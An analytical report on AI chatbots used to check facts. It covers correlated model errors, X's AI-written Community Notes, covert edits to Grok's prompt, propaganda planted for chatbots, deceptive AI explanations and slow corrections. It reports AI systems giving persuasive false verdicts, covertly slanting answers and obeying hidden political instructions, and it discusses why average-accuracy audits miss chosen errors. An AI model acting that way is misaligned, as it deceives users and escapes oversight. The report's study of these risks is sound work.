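| Correlation r | 3 judgements | 10 judgements | 100 judgements | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.35 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
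| 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

For the million readers, s² is 0.05 × 0.95. If their advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.35, the share of readers who are wrong about a claim still averages 5%, but its standard deviation is 13 percentage points instead of 0.02. Few readers are then wrong about a typical claim, but a great many are wrong about some claims, even though each reader has a different adviser.

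The formula covers only the scatter of judgements around their average. If every adviser is biased in the same direction, for example by trusting official statements too readily, the average is biased that way too, whatever the value of r.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models give the same wrong answer. They used two public sets of multiple-choice results, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same option on the questions that both got wrong.

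In the smaller set, pairs agreed on 60% of these questions, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In the larger set, where most questions had ten options, they agreed on 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement in the larger set was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company, and about 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies, so as models improve, their remaining errors may become more alike.

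More recent results suggest the pattern has persisted. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

When a claim is either true or false, models that misjudge it all give the same wrong verdict. Studies of AI "judges", models that grade or label text, measure how much models' errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on three sets of questions about what can be inferred from a text, and found that the nine together were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) used similar questions and found that 32 models were worth about two. People often disagree about the answers to such questions, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that the official answer excludes.

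Product labels leave less room for interpretation, but the result was similar. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judges that labelled online shopping data were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models from different families.

Different systems could make the same errors because they learn from much of the same internet text and companies train them in similar ways. Truth-judging systems may also depend on the same few web pages. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes building an AI note writer for claims about US elections. State and local government sites often blocked it, so it had to wait until a journalist or fact-checker published the same information elsewhere. Other bots that are blocked in the same way will repeat any mistakes in those reports. One system can also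 copy another, as Grok did when it repeated an AI note writer's false claim about the Boston protest.

### What a second chatbot adds

A cautious reader might ask a second chatbot. If each chatbot is wrong about a share e of claims and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong with probability

e² + re(1 − e)

The table uses an error rate of 10% and the correlations from SynthAVE, which may differ from those for news.

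| Second chatbot | Chance that it repeats the first one's error | Error rate when the two agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 10% | 1.2% |
| From another family (r = 0.34) | 41% | 4.6% |
| From the same family (r = 0.53) | 58% | 6.3% |

A second opinion from a chatbot in another family is therefore worth having, since agreement cuts the error rate by more than half. But agreement would cut it to about an eighth if the chatbots made errors independently, so a reader who assumes they do will be far too confident in matching answers. The two chatbots would disagree on about 12% of claims. Grok and Perplexity contradict each other about as often, so these two, at least, do not act as a single arbiter.

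Using one chatbot to grade another has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues had strong models grade other models' answers and found that the graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

Larger panels have had mixed results. In the Colombian law test, the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *Nine Judges*, the panel beat its best member by 0.2 points on one set of questions and lost by 2.5 and 6.5 points on the others. The SynthAVE panel, however, beat every individual judge. A panel can still be useful when it loses to its best member, because readers may not know which system is best for their question.

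Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that diverse groups of models gave fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups on all ten tests. On one test, wrong answers fell from 4.6 to 3.2 per 100 questions, but on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, they fell by only about 0.2.

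In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) attribute some errors to random choices during training. Retraining on the same data with new random choices may avoid these errors. Other errors occur because the training data lack the relevant cases, so every model trained on those data may fail on the same person or question. Only new data can fix that. Chatbots that rely on the same search results have a similar problem with a video whose source nobody has traced. The reader needs new evidence, which a second chatbot may not have.

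### Whether hard questions explain the agreement

Models can get the same questions wrong simply because those questions are hard. Suppose that two models always answer easy questions correctly, that 20% of questions are hard, and that on those each model is right half the time, independently of the other. Each model is then 90% accurate. Both are wrong on 5% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent across all questions. Their errors have a correlation of 0.44, even though neither model copied the other and they share no particular flaw.

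In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much this matters by reanalysing results from the same two leaderboards. They used a statistical model from educational testing to estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess correlation shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

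Jo and colleagues' second experiment suggests the opposite. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the excess correlation almost vanished. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. If all the models in a data set share a blind spot, the analysis classifies the questions they all fail as hard. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of agreement look independent. They conclude that the leaderboard data cannot show which explanation is right.

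The analysis also estimated how difficult each answer option was, so a tempting wrong answer could count as hard to reject. If models choose that answer because they all learned the same myth, many people would call it a shared error, but the analysis counts it as difficulty.

The cause of shared errors makes little difference to readers. In the example with hard questions, when the first model is wrong, the second is wrong half the time, even though the models have nothing in common. But the cause matters for the case against a single arbiter. If difficulty explains most shared errors, replacing one system with ten equally capable ones would leave many of those errors in place, because all ten would struggle with the same claims. The example of a million separate advisers would then set an unrealistic standard and overstate the additional harm from concentration.

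### How far shared errors reach the public

Shared errors mislead the public only if people adopt them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for evidence of this on Metaculus, a forecasting website. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research.

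The figure of 0.77 probably exaggerates how much the models share, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. If two forecasters independently say about 50% on every question, both will be about 50 points too low when the event happens and about 50 points too high when it doesn't. Their errors will be almost perfectly correlated, even though they share nothing but the outcomes they are forecasting.

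To see whether the models' errors had spread to people, Spiro took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and compared the crowd's forecasts before that month with those after January 2023. The crowd moved towards the AI forecasts, but it also moved towards the truth, which explained most of the shift. After allowing for this, the crowd moved only 0.2 points closer for every 10 points of difference between its earlier forecast and the AI forecast, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.36; 95% confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7 points).

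This is some evidence against a large effect on skilled forecasters, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it found. The test period also ended soon after ChatGPT's launch, and the AI forecasts came from later models that nobody could have consulted at the time. The Metaculus crowd was far more accurate than any of the three models, so its members had little reason to follow them. People who ask Grok about an unfamiliar video have less knowledge of their own to rely on.

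The small audience for most answers is a stronger argument that harm is limited. In Bobek and colleagues' data from spring 2025, the median Grok reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Nearly 80% of requests were replies inside existing threads, where casual readers are less likely to see the answer. Most users also asked only once, unlike the readers in the example, who get 100 verdicts from one adviser.

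But errors can still be related when each reply has a small audience. If the same fault affects 10,000 replies with 44 views each, those replies get 440,000 views in total. If the median was still 44 views in early 2026, half of the replies to the roughly 8,100 daily checking requests had at least that many, for a total of at least 178,000 views a day. The real total could be much higher, because a few replies, like the one about the photograph from Gaza, spread widely. We can't tell from these numbers how often many users get the same wrong answer to the same question.

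### Who writes the Community Notes

A visible Community Note appears directly under a post, so everyone who sees the post can read it. The share of these notes written by a few accounts has grown quickly. In the autumn of 2025, CJR reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. By May 2026, eight accounts wrote just over half, and Indicator described the people behind them as a small group of hobbyists and researchers.

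X itself ran most of this activity. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who all work on the programme at X's parent company, describe a system called the Community Writer in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. The system runs on versions of Grok and posts through several accounts. DiResta (2026) counts six such accounts in *Briefing* and gives figures for September.

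| Period | Writers | Share of visible notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Eight AI accounts | 5–10% | CJR |
| December 2025 | All AI accounts | 11% | Indicator |
| Early January 2026 | All AI accounts | About 18% | Indicator |
| 1–21 May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% | Indicator |
| 2–29 June 2026 | X's Community Writer | 52% | Miller and colleagues |
| September 2026 | X's Community Writer (six accounts) | 55% | DiResta |

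Even when only people wrote notes, a small fraction of them produced a large share. In 2024, the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of all helpful notes and the top 7.5% wrote half, according to Indicator. But those authors were separate people with different habits and sources, while X's six accounts run variants of one program.

X has a cost advantage over outsiders. DiResta points out that they have to pay for Grok or for access to posts on X, which X's engineers get for free, though Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer uses the same public interface and follows the same quotas as any other bot. In June, the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000, a volume that a volunteer could hardly afford. About 3,600 of the submitted notes (9%) became visible. That rate is similar to that of other leading bots and below that of some prolific human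 writers, so the notes are not clearly better than those of rivals.

People still decide which notes appear, and they reject or ignore most of them. This is the best reason to think the program's errors do not pass straight to the public. But the rating rule was designed to stop one-sided notes. It protects less against a plausible mistake about a neutral fact, because raters on both sides may accept it.

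The automatic checks before that stage are less independent. A Grok model drafts the note, and another customized Grok model predicts whether people will find it helpful. If both models misread the same video, the second may approve the first one's error. In June, 42% of posts with a visible note had no note proposed by a human, so raters had no human-written alternative to compare. Miller and colleagues interpret this as a sign that contributors were satisfied with the AI note, but some may have planned to write one and found an AI note already there.

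Grok may also have reduced human checking. Indicator describes research that found that requests for notes, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch on X. The timing alone does not prove that Grok caused the declines. The number of visible notes has since grown, and Miller and colleagues report an 86% rise between September 2025 and September 2026.

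Each note concerns a particular post, so a wrong note can mislead the people who read it, whoever wrote it, but not 55% of all readers. When one system writes 55% of notes, however, errors on different posts can share a cause. Among thousands of human writers, some may rely too heavily on a certain news source and others too little. If the Community Writer relies too heavily on it, it may make the same kind of mistake in hundreds of notes on the same war or election. A single change to Grok could also affect most new notes as well as Grok's replies.

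## How owners and outsiders can change the verdicts

Most of the errors described so far were accidents. But whoever controls a truth-judging system can also choose what it gets wrong, and anyone who publishes pages the system reads can do the same to a lesser extent.

### Why a chosen error does more harm than a random one

Suppose a system judges 1,000 claims. A wrong verdict does one unit of harm on 990 of them and 100 units on the other ten, which might include a rumour about a candidate just before an election. The system gets ten verdicts wrong, either at random or because someone picked the ten claims where an error does the most harm.

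| | Random errors | Chosen errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Expected harm | 20 units | 1,000 units |
| Errors an auditor should expect in a random sample of 100 claims | 1 | 1 |

The chosen errors do 50 times as much harm, but an auditor can't distinguish the two systems by testing their average accuracy. The auditor would have to check the ten dangerous claims specifically, and may not know in advance which ones they are. Whoever chooses the errors can also make them all favour the same side and time them so that any correction comes too late.

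Christiano's low-stakes setting depends on developers who want to fix the system's mistakes. Retraining removes an error only if the people in charge of retraining consider it an error. If the owner wanted the error, the delay before correction (k in the formal version) lasts until outsiders notice and apply pressure.

Deliberate errors take effort and carry risks that accidental ones don't. Someone has to write an instruction or build a website, other people may find it, and a company with a reputation for slanted answers may lose users.

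### Changes to Grok in 2025

An owner can change verdicts most quickly by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. An edit takes effect for every user at once, and the owner can undo it just as fast. Further training can build a slant into the model itself, which takes longer but leaves no readable instruction. An owner can also restrict which sources the system searches, as He and colleagues did openly for their experiments.

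On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of the genocide claim and a South African protest song. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports a similar reply to a question about another player's statistics.

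The off-topic answers stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI, which makes Grok, ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then announced that an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, had directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic". According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said the change had bypassed its review process, and it promised extra checks on employees who edit the prompt.

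Even a change that lasts only a few hours can reach many users. At the early-2026 rate of about 8,100 fact-checking requests a day, a six-hour change would apply to about 2,000 requests.

People noticed the May change because Grok brought up South Africa even in answers to questions about subjects like baseball. If the instruction had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, users would have had much less reason to suspect anything, and they might have taken each answer for Grok's usual response on a disputed subject.

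In February of the same year, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI blamed that change, too, on an unauthorized modification. In July, xAI reversed further changes to the prompt after Grok gave racist answers. These cases are known because users saw the instructions or the strange answers, so subtle changes are probably underreported.

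After the May incident, xAI published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Outsiders can now check them for slanted instructions, provided that the published prompts are the ones in use, but they can't detect a slant that comes from training this way. A review process can stop an employee from acting alone, but not an owner who has the authority to approve changes.

Nobody has shown publicly that Musk ordered the May change. AFP's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* reports that when the AI expert David Caswell asked Grok who was responsible, it named Musk as the "most likely" culprit, but Grok had no evident access to that information. In the same report, Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, said she was especially concerned that Grok had mishandled very sensitive questions after receiving instructions to give pre-authorized answers.

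### Foreign propaganda aimed at chatbots

Outsiders can't edit the prompt, but they can change what the system finds. A chatbot that searches the web summarizes the pages it retrieves, so a false claim that appears on enough pages may end up in its answer. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes NewsGuard's research on Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites that publishes false claims mainly to influence chatbots rather than human readers. An earlier NewsGuard audit, in July 2024, found that ten leading models repeated claims from another Russian operation 31.75% of the time. The models failed to recognize that sites with names such as the "Boston Times" were Russian propaganda, according to Lawfare.

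More recent evidence is more favorable to the chatbots. In mid-July 2026, the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested how AI systems handled 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. According to Huo, the researchers wrote two questions for each narrative, a neutral one ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the falsehood was true ("why did this happen?"). They put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, which produced 180 answers, and entered the same questions into four search engines.

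An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot pointed out that the premise was wrong.

The chatbots also failed less often than ordinary search engines. A search engine counted as failing only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the false claim uncritically, and a chatbot only if it didn't challenge the claim in any way.

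AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both the chatbots and the search links. Overall, they debunked the claims more than half the time, but less often than the chatbots did, and they left claims unchallenged more often than the search links did. Google's AI Overview debunked most of the claims, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for almost every question, and Bing for fewer than half.

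Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative, and that many "failed" answers gave useful context and links. That is a fair point about how often ordinary users would meet these errors, but propagandists have the best chance with rare questions because few reliable pages compete with the planted ones. In a working paper that Huo cites, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

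The test covered only 15 narratives, and some were months old. The chatbots might do worse in the first hours after a false claim appears.

A chatbot can retrieve propaganda and still reject it. The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them, and ChatGPT wrote that some figures about a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media. But Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed than when it succeeded. Those sources may have caused the failures, or few other sources may have covered the narratives on which it failed.

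States can also shape answers through the text that models learn from. Huo reports a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found a similar pattern in other countries with little media freedom. A government that controls the press in its language may therefore influence chatbots without targeting them.

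### Partisan sites that look like local news

Material can favour one candidate without containing a false statement. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the US House of Representatives shortly before the November 2026 elections. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann at the top, with the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and cited a website called the Kalamazoo Beacon.

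The Beacon describes itself as a source of reporting on southwest Michigan, but it had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. It is one of ten sites that each promote one Democrat in a close House race. The ten belong to a network of 37 sites identified by VisionHeight, a digital security firm. NPR could not find out who runs them, and the Democrats' House campaign committee denied involvement. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those in NPR's test.

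McCann may well have had the most detailed published plan. If so, ChatGPT's statement would pass an accuracy test, and a fact-checker would have no false claim to correct. The problem is that an undisclosed campaign helped decide which facts the voter read first, and accuracy tests don't measure that kind of influence.

A local election, like an obscure foreign rumour, is a good target because few other people write about it. Prominent national claims are different. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford Cyber Policy Center, describes DeVerna and colleagues' test of models with web search on PolitiFact's claims. Of the sources the models cited that NewsGuard had scored, nearly 99% were generally credible, though the mix of sources leaned left. Sixteen articles can matter a great deal in one congressional district but would probably make little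 difference to a question about the president.

Companies can limit the problem. Google's products avoided promoting the sites that ChatGPT cited, according to Huo. But campaigns have an incentive to find new ways to influence chatbots. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, described to NPR a "competition for curation", in which campaigns try to get chatbots to pick up material that favours their own side and damages their opponents.

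### A false verdict with a persuasive reason

A chatbot steered towards a verdict will usually give reasons for it. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested how much such reasons add to a verdict's persuasiveness. They showed 1,192 Americans 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia. Participants rated each statement from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI system's verdict and could then change their rating. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model.

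Many of the deceptive reasons used plausible details. For example, in response to a false headline about an event called "Abort-a-Palooza", the system generated the claim that Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and other health care, had announced a bus tour with a different name.

| Wrong verdict on | Estimated effect of the verdict alone | Further effect of a deceptive reason |
|---|---|---|
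| A false headline | +0.71 points | +0.32 points |
| A true headline | −1.72 points | −0.72 points |

In both rows, the reason increased the wrong verdict's effect by more than 40%. Every participant received verdicts, so the estimates compare wrong verdicts with right ones. The effect would probably be smaller if compared with no verdict.

Danry and colleagues also found, in a comparison they had not planned, that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. Part of the reason may be that people who already lean towards the truth have less room to change their beliefs when an honest explanation agrees with them, so the finding doesn't show that lies are more persuasive in themselves.

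Readers believed false headlines less when the stated reason did not imply the verdict. The difference was 0.35 points, roughly as much as adding an explanation had raised belief. But participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly more resistant to deceptive explanations, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe a false one after reading such an explanation.

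In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, explanations did not significantly increase reliance on wrong verdicts, but nobody had written them to deceive, and participants could open the sources. Danry's participants saw a reason without any source, and the researchers had removed weak or irrelevant reasons. An owner who wanted a particular verdict could do the same.

An answer key can easily be wrong. One of the paper's own examples marks "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The mistake affects the trivia questions, not the headline results in the table.

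### Eight weeks of covert slant

The best evidence that covert influence has little effect comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. This version was meant to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. The other participants kept the normal chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

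| | Covert slant for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The effect of the covert slant on support for the payment was too small to distinguish from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7 points). The openly persuasive conversation changed attitudes about ten times as much.

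One obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen the subject because it relates to many everyday questions about work and money, but only a third of the slanted chatbot's users encountered it in the first five weeks, so they added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Even with these additions, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. Abortion, by comparison, came up in 0.04% of conversations.

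The scarcity of openings does not fully explain the small effect. Among people who encountered the slanted arguments because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many slanted arguments as those with the fewest, yet their attitudes did not change more. A passing remark seems to persuade much less than a discussion. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a slanted conversation and 212 in the open one.

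Users of the slanted chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it significantly less during the study. A company that slanted its chatbot more would probably have more influence, but more of its users would notice.

### From policy opinions to verdicts on facts

The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily change political opinions with occasional hints. Verdicts on facts differ in several ways. The main obstacle for Velez's chatbot was that it had to wait for a chance to bring up its subject, whereas someone who asks "is this true?" has already brought up the subject, and the answer is about nothing else.

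Beliefs about facts may also be easier to change than opinions. A person's view of basic income depends on their values and interests as well as on what they know, while a belief about where someone filmed a video may rest on very little. In He and colleagues' experiments, a false alarm lowered trust by one point, which is twice the effect of the open conversation about basic income and about 20 times that of the covert slant. Misses had a smaller effect. The comparison is only approximate because the experiments measured different things.

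Changing what people believe does not always change their opinions, though. Suppose an owner makes a chatbot reject a true story that would help a candidate. If 5% of users ask about the story and the verdict persuades one in eight of them, about 0.6% of all users stop believing the story, and only some of those would vote differently. This is no larger than the one-point shift that Velez's chatbot produced in eight weeks. A shift of either size could still decide a very close election, but it would not give an owner control over what the public thinks.

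The calculation depends on the share of people who see the verdict. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to figures from Anthropic that Velez and colleagues cite. A verdict shown under a popular post or above search results could reach a large part of the audience for a claim without any such conversation.

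Opinions and facts also differ in how easily outsiders can expose a slant. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors could regularly put the same questions to chatbots and look for politicized changes in the answers. This would work well against a slant that affects many subjects. A false verdict on a single claim is much harder to find, but anyone who finds it can use evidence to show that it is wrong. It is harder to prove that a chatbot's emphasis on one side of a policy debate is improper.

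Suspicion can also reduce an owner's influence. Republicans and Democrats already react differently to a fact-check when they know it comes from Grok, so a slant that people associate with its owner may persuade mainly those who trust that owner. Planted sources may arouse less suspicion, because the verdict comes from a system the reader may consider neutral. Velez and colleagues note that biased sources could have larger effects than those they found. They slanted their chatbot only through its instructions, so the experiment can't show how much a network like the one behind the Kalamazoo Beacon changes what voters believe.

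## Whether wrong verdicts are corrected before they do damage

An error, accidental or deliberate, does less damage if someone corrects it before anyone acts on it. The last premise of the everyday argument is that this usually happens. That premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because a company can withdraw one wrong verdict without fixing the fault that caused it.

### Ten days of false ballot deadlines

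Joe Biden left the US presidential race on 21 July 2024. Within hours, people were sharing an answer from Grok falsely stating that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states, including Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania. All nine could still change their candidates for president and vice-president. The chief election officials of five of these states protested to Elon Musk in a letter of 5 August, published by the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024). They wrote that Grok had repeated the false answer until 31 July and that copies of it had reached millions of people. Minnesota's office also accused X of delaying the correction after learning that the answer was false (press release, *Secretary Simon Joins Four Secretaries of State in Letter to X Corporation*, 2024).

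Only paying subscribers could use Grok at the time, so most of those millions probably saw screenshots, which did not change when Grok was corrected.

After correcting the one answer, X made a broader fix. Fernando (2024), in *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot*, reported on 26 August that Grok now put a link to Vote.gov, an official voting website, before its answers about elections. The broader fix took up to 36 days, compared with ten for the single answer. It was not especially difficult, since ChatGPT was already sending people who asked such questions to a site run by the states' election officials.

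The documented harm is that a false statement about an election spread widely and officials had to spend time rebutting it. Voters may also have acted on it, for instance by taking "ballot deadline" to mean a deadline for voting, but the officials named no voter who did so. They also did not explain how they arrived at "millions".

### Adding up the harm from one error

Suppose that an error reaches r new people an hour, convinces a share d of them and stands for T hours. When the correction comes, drT people believe it. Suppose also that a share q of them go on believing it, and that the belief can do harm until hour D, such as the close of voting. The total time that people spend believing the error is then

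½drT² + qdrT(D − T)

The first term covers the time before the correction. It contains T² because a longer delay both misleads more people and leaves each of them misled for longer. The second term covers the belief that remains after the correction.

For the ballot error, "millions" might mean two million people over 240 hours, or about 8,300 an hour. The table is based on the assumptions that one in eight people believed the answer, which is roughly the effect of a false alarm in DeVerna's 2023 experiment, and that 55% of those still believed it after the correction. One person-day is one person believing the error for one day.

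| Time to correction | People reached | People misled | Person-days of belief before the correction | Person-days from the correction to election day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8,300 | 1,040 | 20 | 61,000 |
| 1 day | 200,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 | 1.5 million |
| 10 days | 2 million | 250,000 | 1.25 million | 13.3 million |

These numbers are rough, but the pattern does not depend much on them. Election day was 97 days after the correction, so over 90% of the total in every row comes from belief that persisted after the correction. A faster correction helps mainly by limiting how many people are misled.

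The table also assumes that everyone who was misled hears the correction. If only one in ten does, the last figure rises from 13.3 million to about 23 million person-days. If a chatbot starts giving the right answer without announcing the change, few of the people who saw a screenshot of the wrong answer will find out.

A ten-day delay can be tolerable in July, but if the same error had begun on 30 October, Grok would still have been repeating it on election day, and the correction would have come too late for every voter.

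Posts also tend to get most of their views early, while the calculation spreads them evenly. If an error's hourly reach halves every 12 hours, three-quarters of its eventual audience sees it on the first day, and a correction on the tenth day spares almost nobody. A correction attached to the post can slow its remaining spread. CJR cites research in which posts with a visible Community Note drew fewer reposts and likes. Martin Saveski, one of the researchers, said earlier notes were more likely to reduce engagement.

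### How much belief survives a correction

Falsehoods can keep influencing people after they are corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. The experiments on warning labels give a rough idea of its size. In Clayton and colleagues' experiment, belief in false headlines was about 55% as high with a "Rated false" tag as without one, and about two-thirds as high with the milder "Disputed" tag. In Pennycook's first experiment, the average accuracy rating of false headlines was 85% as high with Facebook's warning as without it.

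These percentages could be too low for real corrections, because participants saw the label together with the headline. Someone who has believed a claim for ten days, and perhaps repeated it to friends, may be less likely to change their mind. The percentages could also be too high, because a short tag gives no reasons, unlike the chatbots in He's experiments. None of these experiments measured the input for the formula, which is how much belief remains when a chatbot misleads someone and a correction follows days later.

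*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of people using AI systems to complete tasks. Nearly all measured whether people relied on the system's output, but few measured whether they doubted or checked it.

The review does cast doubt on whether warning people in advance works. A standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another study, warnings made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of the specific falsehoods they read. Warnings that described where a system tends to fail worked better, though the evidence is limited. Grok's answer about the ballot deadlines carried a general notice asking users to verify it. Given these results, the notice probably made little difference.

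### The Boston crowd

The "No Kings" error spread faster than the ballot error, and journalists caught it faster. MSNBC showed the crowd on Boston Common at about 11:35 a.m. on 18 October 2025. An AI note writer then drafted the note that dated the footage to 2017, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim on 19 October. Copeland, Ma and Malhotra published a rebuttal on BBC Verify's live page the next morning, and MSNBC confirmed the date of the footage to the fact-checking site Lead Stories the same day. By 21 October, PolitiFact found that Cruz's post was no longer on his account.

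Published corrections therefore appeared within two days of the broadcast. It is less clear how long Grok kept repeating the error. BBC Verify reported that, after a member of its team posted on X, Grok eventually corrected itself and began to cite BBC Verify. However, the That's Nonsense article *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* describes Grok misdating the video for much of a week. Both accounts may be right, since Grok writes a new answer to each request and can give one user the correction while still giving another the error.

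The screenshots also changed what the draft note meant. Lead Stories found one in a post accusing MSNBC of faking a massive turnout, even though the note called the rally "indeed a large event with tens of thousands attending". The note's three links were about protests in 2017, and none supported its claim about the footage. Readers could have caught the error by opening the links, but they couldn't do that from a screenshot.

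The documented harm is a wave of false accusations against MSNBC and the Democrats who had shared its footage. It is unknown whether the public came to believe that the protest was small, and there seems to be no total for how many people saw the claim. It is also uncertain how much the AI systems contributed. CJR treats the screenshots as the basis for Cruz's post, while PolitiFact writes only that Grok "might have contributed" to the misinformation. Cruz's office did not answer PolitiFact's questions. Some conservative politicians and accounts were already trying to discredit the crowd counts, so they may have needed little persuading.

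Grok had made nearly the same mistake five weeks earlier. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025) is about a police video of a crowd in London on 13 September, which Grok wrongly dated to an anti-lockdown protest in 2020. People had corrected the London verdict, but Grok still had the underlying weakness when MSNBC's footage appeared. In Christiano's terms, the delay k lasts until someone has repaired that weakness, so it was longer than the time it took to correct any one of these verdicts.

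### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. At least 160 people died, most of them children. According to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, mentions of Grok on X rose that day to 1.8 million, from a daily average of 1.27 million. (Those include every kind of mention, not just requests for a fact-check.)

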